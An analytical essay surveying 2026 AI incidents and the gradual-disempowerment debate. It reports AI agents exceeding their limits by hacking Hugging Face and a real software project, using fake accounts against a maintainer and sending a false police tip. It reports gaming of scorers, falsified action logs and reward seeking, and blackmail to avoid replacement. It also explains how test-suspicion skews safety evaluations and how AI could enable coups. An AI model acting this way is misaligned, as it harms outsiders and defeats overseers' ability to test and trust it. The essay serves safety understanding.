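Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out what the flags were. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would fail anyone who had not used the specified flaw. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and got full marks without attacking anybody.

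The agents' main aim was a good score, but two thirds of them also sought computers or credentials. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, even for a goal as minor as passing an exam. In Bales's terms, these resources gave the agents power to do things, and the agents took them without permission. None of the reasons in the table concerns power over people. Agents often tried to get round automated checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive humans.

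Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit a simple desire for high scores. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn from them. "We should obey collective," one wrote. Another passed its notes to an agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, so the project continued after individual agents had stopped. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of this.

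The agents also deferred to each other in a way they did not defer to people. One asked the board for permission to email a real researcher about access to some data. Another refused because this would be unwanted contact, and the first obeyed. METR found no agent that alerted a human to what was going on, and at most six that considered it. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

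METR's account of motives has some weak points. The reasons an agent writes down may not be the real causes of what it does. The three investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they did not have time to check the classifications in the table carefully. Still, the count was 97 out of 100, so many classifications could be wrong without changing the main finding.

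OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour "reward hacking", which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. It describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

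That is reassuring about customers' agents, if it holds up. But "outlier" is a misleading word, because the model had learned to cheat before July, even if the circumstances then were unusual. OpenAI's own review found that cheating had become more common over the course of training, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post with a tool that couldn't do it. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time, and got its reward.

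### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

Later in July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set several models a hacking exercise and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, which leaves one of the 79 runs by other models.

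In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) found that it did no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 had a flag to retrieve, and it seems to have carried out the attack to finish that task rather than to gain lasting power. It is a little less clear whether the means were forbidden. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) points out that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. But a model given a practice target shouldn't need a separate instruction to leave other people's systems alone.

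Mythos 5's behaviour would be more excusable if it had believed the maintainer was a fictional character. AISI could not tell at first whether it had. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulated copies to find out. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

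In these replays, AISI also found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. It should have if the model was attacking because it believed it was in a simulation, so that belief looks more like a rationalisation than a cause. This isn't conclusive, because the people in the replays were simulated, and the model may have correctly doubted what the researchers told it.

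### Claude on real websites

Claude had a much better excuse in four other cases, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the connection live. Anthropic notes that the models kept to the exercise and did not coordinate or conceal what they were doing. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, although Claude did much of the reading.

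In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers actions that Claude took on real websites, including some that belong to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

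In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through their website on unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip ended up as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip could waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, even though it gives the model no power over anyone. A system can therefore do harm while carrying out a task, even if it has no goal beyond that task.

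### Were these just badly run tests?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have grouped together incidents that had different causes. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas Anthropic and Meta connected models to the internet by accident and AISI did so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Sceptics can add that the testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that are active in the versions customers use.

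Martin is probably right that close monitoring would have prevented most of the harm. But although a lack of monitoring explains why nobody stopped the agents, it does not explain why they attacked. Poor monitoring was also only part of what went wrong at OpenAI. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were exchanging messages and misusing an internal system, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. They knew this almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, but did not see how serious it was.

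The safeguards were switched off, which is a better reason to doubt that customers' agents would do the same. It is a weak reason to doubt that agents inside AI companies would, because they often run without those safeguards. Those agents may also be the most capable in existence.

### Pleasing the grader

The agents that attacked Hugging Face put enormous effort into satisfying a scorer. It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether training makes models try to satisfy scorers in general, because output that scores well is usually also what the user wants, such as code that works.

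Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They tested versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, from different stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for attempts that score well. The run included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. In an invented example, a model might learn that graders give short answers higher scores and that users prefer long ones, and the length of its next answer would show which preference it followed.

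Later versions sided with the grader more often. All the versions came from the same training run, so the training itself is the most likely cause. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, but it doesn't show how strong this tendency is in the models now on sale, because their developers also give them safety training. Van der Weij and colleagues' *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect more of this behaviour. Its framework predicts that if a developer spreads the same amount of computing over more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work in all of them, such as seeking reward.

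A model can pursue a high score without having power as a goal. It might still try to take over the grader, as the July agents did, if that looked like the most reliable way to score well. It would also have a reason to behave well whenever it expected this to earn a high score, so its behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

### When models suspect a test

In one test, Anthropic puts models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else, and counts how often they use files or credentials from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the newest model, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%. Taken at face value, these figures mean Anthropic cut the rate by more than nine tenths within a few months.

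Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was in a test, which Anthropic admits makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. When AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

It is easy to see how suspicion could distort the results. If a model suspects a test in a share s of its runs, misbehaves at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the rest, then researchers will see:

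observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of the runs where it suspects the situation isn't real and in 40% of the others. If it is suspicious in 10% of its runs, it will misbehave in 36.2% of them overall. If its successor is suspicious in 95%, the overall rate drops to 3.9%, even though the successor is just as likely to misbehave when it thinks the situation is real. These numbers are invented and aren't evidence that this happened with Claude, but a drop as large as the one Anthropic measured could happen without any improvement in how models behave when they aren't suspicious.

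In some experiments, models behaved better when they suspected they were being tested. In one that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 handled email at an invented company, where it learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it had written that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5% of those in which it had written that it was in a test. The blackmail is also closer to power-seeking than anything in the July incidents, since the model was trying to avoid being replaced. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, though its case studies from 2026 still include models that protected another model, or steered a human colleague, against a user's instructions.

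Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that an attack would not affect anyone real, and went ahead. A model has less reason to hold back if it thinks it is in a hacking game, but more if it thinks somebody is assessing its character. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to their results, since the right correction depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is in.

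The same problem affects AISI's comparison of Mythos 5 with newer Claude models, which attacked less in the replays but more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater suspicion explains the change. It is hard to settle this by looking only at runs in which the model wasn't suspicious, because a model that raises the possibility of a test 96% of the time leaves few such runs. A model might also suspect a test without writing it down.

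Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, particularly because Mythos 5 had such poor reasons for believing it was in one. But testers can't treat good behaviour the same way, because a model may behave well only because it suspects a simulation. Tests of this kind are therefore now better at finding unsafe models than at confirming that a model is safe.

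### Is the risk low because the models are safe?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

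METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If METR is right, this reassurance will weaken as models improve, even if their conduct gets no worse. Their conduct may not get worse, because when AISI measured how often models tried to cheat on its hacking tests, every model sometimes did, but more capable models did not clearly try more or less often. AISI infers that the details of training matter a lot, so developers may be able to reduce cheating while making models more capable.

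But the same inclination does more damage in a more capable system. The agents in July never found a general way to fool the scorer. At least 96 of them falsified parts of the record of their own actions, but every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment. More capable agents might find a general way to fool the scorer and might hide their falsifications, leaving investigators with less evidence. Better AI also helps investigators, who could not have got through the July material without AI, but only if they can trust the AI that reads the material.

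METR's verdict also covers only the models that existed in July. Models are improving fast, and in November Anthropic gave the same "low" rating to Mythos 5.2, a stronger model. To keep that rating as its models become more capable, Anthropic will increasingly need evidence that they would not try to cause a catastrophe, or that its safeguards would stop them if they did.

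## Could people lose control without any machine taking it?

Suppose that AI systems passed every test and went on behaving well afterwards. People might still lose control of their future by handing over, one at a time, the decisions that shape it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* gives a short version of this worry:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
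2. People will therefore hand them most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to make decisions that nobody handed them, because they will be good at manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

"Better" here can mean wiser, faster or cheaper, so people could still hand many decisions to a machine with mediocre judgement because it is cheaper. Step 3 involves machines taking control, but steps 1, 2 and 4 form an argument without it.

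The main objection is that software that outperforms its owners, such as a chess program on a phone, doesn't usually disempower them. Anti-lock brakes determine many times a second whether to release a wheel, but the driver still chooses where to go.

The number of decisions people hand over is therefore a poor measure of how much control they have lost. Better measures are whether they can tell that the machine is doing what they want and whether they can take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

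Ajeya Cotra, quoted by AI Impacts, gives an example of someone who lacks these safeguards. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He owns all of it, but he can't tell from an interview which applicant has his interests at heart. Most adults are not in his position when they buy software, so step 4 needs a reason to think they will be.

### What institutions need from people

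Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control mainly by losing bargaining power. They think that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so neglecting people too badly would damage the systems themselves. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. If AI did the work instead, the dependence would weaken. So would some of the deliberate steering, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

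In the American economy, about 60% of output goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Someone can buy a coffee because her job pays her and because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. If machines did all these jobs, she would lose her wages, and companies would have less reason to make what she wants. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower and more expensive than rivals that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines harder to do without.

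Ideas have so far needed people to pay attention to them and pass them on. Harmful ideas spread too, but a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can also write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea might one day spread even while harming everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and even other companies' models could easily adopt the same character.

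States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly why governments built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders. They can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours, while an automated police force would refuse only if somebody had designed it to.

A government could step in to protect people who had lost their economic power, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Money, culture and law influence each other whether or not the result is good for people. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence legislation and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could use theirs to argue for more automation. Protecting people in one area can also leave them more exposed in another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, they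 all depend on its goodwill.

This could happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a thousand employers each pay a thousandth of a country's wages. When one automates, the country loses 0.1% of its wages and the employer's customers get a cheaper service, so hardly anyone would want to forbid it. If all thousand automate, the wages are gone, although no employer did anything worse than the others. The last few may not want to automate, but their rivals will undercut them if they don't.

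### A treasury that can do without wages

Some governments already live largely on oil or similar income, and political scientists call them rentier states. As Kulveit and colleagues explain, people who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and a government with its own income can spend it on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Profits from AI might play the same role as oil.

Imagine a democracy that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. Employers replace clerks, drivers and accountants with AI, so wages fall and profits rise. The government sensibly taxes the profits and pays an allowance to people who have lost their jobs. Some years later, most of its money comes from a dozen companies that run data centres. Closing a university would now cost the treasury very little, but losing one of those companies would cause a budget shortfall. A general strike, which would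 once have stopped the trains and cut off the government's income, would now do neither. The government has also automated much of the police and the army, which saved both money and lives.

Then the government decides to cut the allowance and postpone an election. People can object, but they have few ways left to punish it for ignoring them. They also depend on the allowance, so the government has gained power over them.

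The last step is the least certain. Citizens can vote until the government postpones the election, and ministers who expect to obey the result have to care what voters think. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Retired people no longer earn wages or serve in the army, but politicians court them because they vote.

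These examples are only partly reassuring. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and police stations, and workers have reasons to support retired people, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had a government that could do without almost everybody, so we don't know how well elections would hold up under one.

### Evidence from people who use AI

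Researchers cannot study a whole society that has gone through this process, but they have begun to measure how AI affects individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, the researchers mostly rated the potential for each problem, from none to severe. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. The potential was severe for judgements when users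 systematically left moral questions to Claude, and for actions when users let it make many of their decisions.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though still above one in 10,000. The researchers also found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying "It wasn't me." The researchers found no signs that the harm had happened for value judgements.

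The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that trained its models only to please users might make the problem worse. However, the researchers tested a model that predicts which answers people prefer and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour much. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

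The study covers only one company's assistant and treats each conversation separately. Someone who followed bad advice and never mentioned it again would not show up as harmed, so the reported rates of actual harm are probably too low. The AI rater also made mistakes, though over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Experiments are better at showing what AI causes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of fractions or reading questions, and the others worked without it. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three questions. People could skip a question, and wrong answers cost them nothing. After excluding people who failed basic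 checks, the researchers found:

| Trial | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had copied GPT-5's answers. In the second trial they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

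People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers did worst in the second trial, solving 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. This suggests that how people use AI matters, but participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them might explain the result.

These trials are good evidence that people perform worse just after losing an assistant, but weak evidence of lasting harm, because each session took about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards. Some participants may have done worse simply because they were annoyed to lose a useful tool and earned nothing extra for effort.

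Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but losing a skill is very different from losing power. As Sharma and colleagues point out, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not worse off in any way that matters here. People can also lose power while keeping their skills, just as American horses lost their place on farms when they could still pull a plough.

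Skills matter more for taking decisions back from AI. A hospital that wants to stop using AI to read scans needs radiologists who can still read them. We can infer very little about a radiologist with twenty years of practice from fifteen minutes of fraction problems, though we may be able to infer a bit more about a student who never learns to work without help.

### Would everybody lose power?

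Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everybody would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the human owners of capital. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any AI systems that earned money. The main AI powers and companies might have only a few dozen leaders between them. These leaders would have strong reasons to stay in charge and truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and their small number would give them a good chance of reaching an agreement.

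Davidson therefore guesses that, even if researchers had solved the technical problem of alignment, all humans losing power would be about ten times less likely than the world ending up with extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his notes very rough.

In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit argued that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has practically no say over how much it collects or what the government does with the money. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant. AI systems loyal to the institution might keep it running while its human leaders merely approved what the systems did.

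One reader objected that English kings did not lose their power gently, since Charles I was executed. The reader is right about the history, which looks more like a takeover. But the monarchy also shows that an office can survive long after losing most of its power, which is the part of the comparison Kulveit needs.

Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by rule by their AI. If some leaders accepted, their rivals might have to do the same to keep up. Truthful advisers might not prevent this, because leaders today regularly ignore good advice. Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his story, people who profit from handing over power adopt beliefs that justify it, and AI companies stop selling models that output truths these people don't want to hear. He found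 the story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

Davidson's ranking seems reasonable, since a process that disempowers everybody must also defeat the people best placed to stop it.

The ranking is much less comforting for everybody else, because if a few people kept all the power, almost everyone would be in the same position as the citizens whose government no longer needed their taxes. A co-author of the paper also replied that a danger can deserve attention even if it is less likely than a takeover.

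### Could people fix it as they went along?

Davidson also argues that a slow process gives people time to respond. He expects them to understand the problem better once it has begun, to have AI to help them, and to try harder the more they stand to lose. He concludes that much of the work can wait. California's order taking Waymo's cars off its freeways supports his argument, since officials withdrew the cars' permission soon after they made mistakes. But officials could do this with little disruption because millions of Californians still know how to drive.

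Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment badly underestimate resistance. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, so they describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the technology has arrived. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether states and cultures could push back, but say much more about how this could fail than how it could succeed.

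People can resist or repair a loss of control only if they notice it in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the loss may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded their authority. It may even be pleasant. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that in the short run it "probably looks really good for the average human", because goods and services would become better and cheaper. He also admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small income forever.

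With better measurements, people could notice they were losing control while living standards were still rising. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of companies' major decisions that AI mostly makes, and how complicated laws become. Acting on the warning would be harder, because a country that limited AI on its own might fall behind others that didn't. According to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, researchers think people should prepare now.

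Davidson is probably right that people will know much more later, but they may be less able to act on what they know. A strike works best while employers still need workers, and an agency can go back to human staff only while it can still find people to hire. That is a good reason to protect these options early, even if much of the research can wait.

### Does it take bad machines, or very good ones?

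Davidson thinks that the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misalignment or end with a few people in power. Kulveit replied that these versions don't need misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of. For example, a company that wants clicks might have an AI system that faithfully writes clickbait. The system does what the company wants, so the conflict is between the company and everybody else. Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means, since Kulveit agrees that the argument would fail if it meant that AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought.

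Part of it is about facts. Davidson expects moderate misalignment to be short-lived, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. One of the paper's authors expects well-aligned systems to perform worse than less careful ones, so that competition would keep people from using them even if researchers knew how to build them. Nobody yet knows how large that penalty will be. (Whether people should want to keep control from a truly well-aligned AI is a separate question about values.)

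Misalignment would still make the process more dangerous. One reader of Davidson's notes pointed out that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy couldn't run without people.

The early stages don't require machines that can do everything people can. In the treasury example, machines had to do the jobs that paid most of the taxes, but they didn't need to be able to raise a child. Machines still seem some way from doing those jobs, given that AI agents complete about 16% of freelance projects.

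A complete loss would require much more, because any group that machines can't replace keeps some power. If data centres need human electricians, the electricians can go on strike. That power would last only until other people or machines could do the work. In 1981 American air traffic controllers walked out, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work couldn't run a full service at first, but they kept enough planes flying for the government to hold out. Machines might likewise end people's bargaining power before they matched people at every essential job, but they would have to do all of those jobs tolerably well, including the physical ones.

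## Who is the "humanity" that these discussions speak for?

People have conflicting interests. President Reagan could break the air traffic controllers' strike because enough other people were willing to do their jobs. Machines may give some people new ways to get what they want at others' expense. Yet those who warn about advanced AI usually speak of "humanity" as if it were one party. In autumn 2026, for example, campaigners for an international agreement to slow AI down named their movement Team Human, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*.

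### Seven appeals

In March 2023, thousands of people began signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). They wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind later signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

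The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. Its supporters want to ban AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, as a supporter.

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to safeguarding the human person in an age of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical about industrial workers, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date connects AI with a much older worry about livelihoods. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight,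 Catholic World News reported.

The other three appeals come from inside the industry. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, proposing laws to slow the most advanced AI development. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* the same day.

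| Appeal | Who speaks | Loss named | Is advanced AI coming regardless? | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Researchers, executives, members of the public | Control of civilisation, jobs, people's place as the cleverest beings | No | AI companies, or governments if they won't |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | AI scientists, company heads, public figures | Extinction | Not addressed | Nobody in particular |
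| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, religious leaders, politicians, celebrities | Control; the press release adds livelihood, freedom, dignity and extinction | No | Presumably governments |
| Pope Leo XIV, May 2026, with his October talk | The head of the Catholic Church | Human responsibility and the safety of the human person | AI is already here | Institutions, especially international ones |
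| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Control of AI systems | Rapid progress is likely unless rivals coordinate | The US government, as part of an international effort |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive | Control of AI systems, and safety from misuse | Largely yes, but people can choose the pace | Lawmakers and AI companies |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive and president | Humanity's control over its own future | Smarter AI should come, but superintelligence is optional | Every leading AI company |

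Control appears in most of the rows, but the speakers mean different things by it. Amodei and the employees mainly worry that people will lose control of AI systems, while Altman and Brockman worry about control of the future. Relative status gets much less attention. The 2023 letter comes closest to raising it when it asks whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

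Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These would protect people's rank in ability, but Altman and Brockman want them in order to keep people in control. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it were far beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The education writer Stephen Downes, in a commentary with the same title as their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He has a point, because Altman expects the limits to rise as confidence in safety grows, and a limit that keeps rising might never stop anyone.

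### Inevitable for whom?

Whether advanced AI is inevitable depends on whose choice we mean. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would carry on, so the technology looks close to inevitable to any one company. It would be much less inevitable if all the companies stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position in the same terms that Chin and colleagues use for the nuclear arms race.

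A company can still do a little on its own. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. But Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes people can build AI safely, that it will bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

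Aguirre thinks governments could stop the race. Only a few companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so officials could track the chips and cap how much computing power anybody used. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. A decision in humanity's name might therefore need only two governments and a handful of companies, which makes it more feasible but gives people in countries such as Brazil and Nigeria no part in it.

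### Who asked humanity?

Nobody chose the people in the table to represent humanity. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, came close to claiming that they did when he said that no AI developer had asked "humanity if this is OK" and added, "We did". The institute had polled Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. In that poll, 64% thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

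The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to be relying on the finding that only 5% supported the present state of unregulated development, but someone can want both regulation and a race. Americans are also unusually anxious about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew did not ask about superintelligence, so South Koreans might still dislike the idea, but we can't infer that from a poll of Americans.

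The employees who signed the letter don't claim to speak for humanity, and the letter would be a poor guide even to opinion inside their companies. On the day it came out, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Those who hadn't signed may have disagreed with the letter or just not seen it yet.

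Even the signatories may agree on less than it appears. Nate Soares of MIRI complains that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" will make readers think of models that break out of tests, while many signatories have in mind machines that wipe people out. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks this was the right choice, because it let people with different fears sign. That is good politics, but the vaguer a statement is, the less we can learn from a long list of names about what the signatories have in common.

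### Power for a few people

The appeals themselves don't consistently treat humans as one side. Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and Altman and Brockman consider AI from a "national" perspective as well as a "human" one. Some people could gain enormously from AI at others' expense, most clearly in a coup.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. People who want to seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate. The hardliners who tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI company could train secret loyalties into systems that an army later bought,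 and those systems might pass the loyalties on to the successors they helped build. Or a small group could keep the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design to itself.

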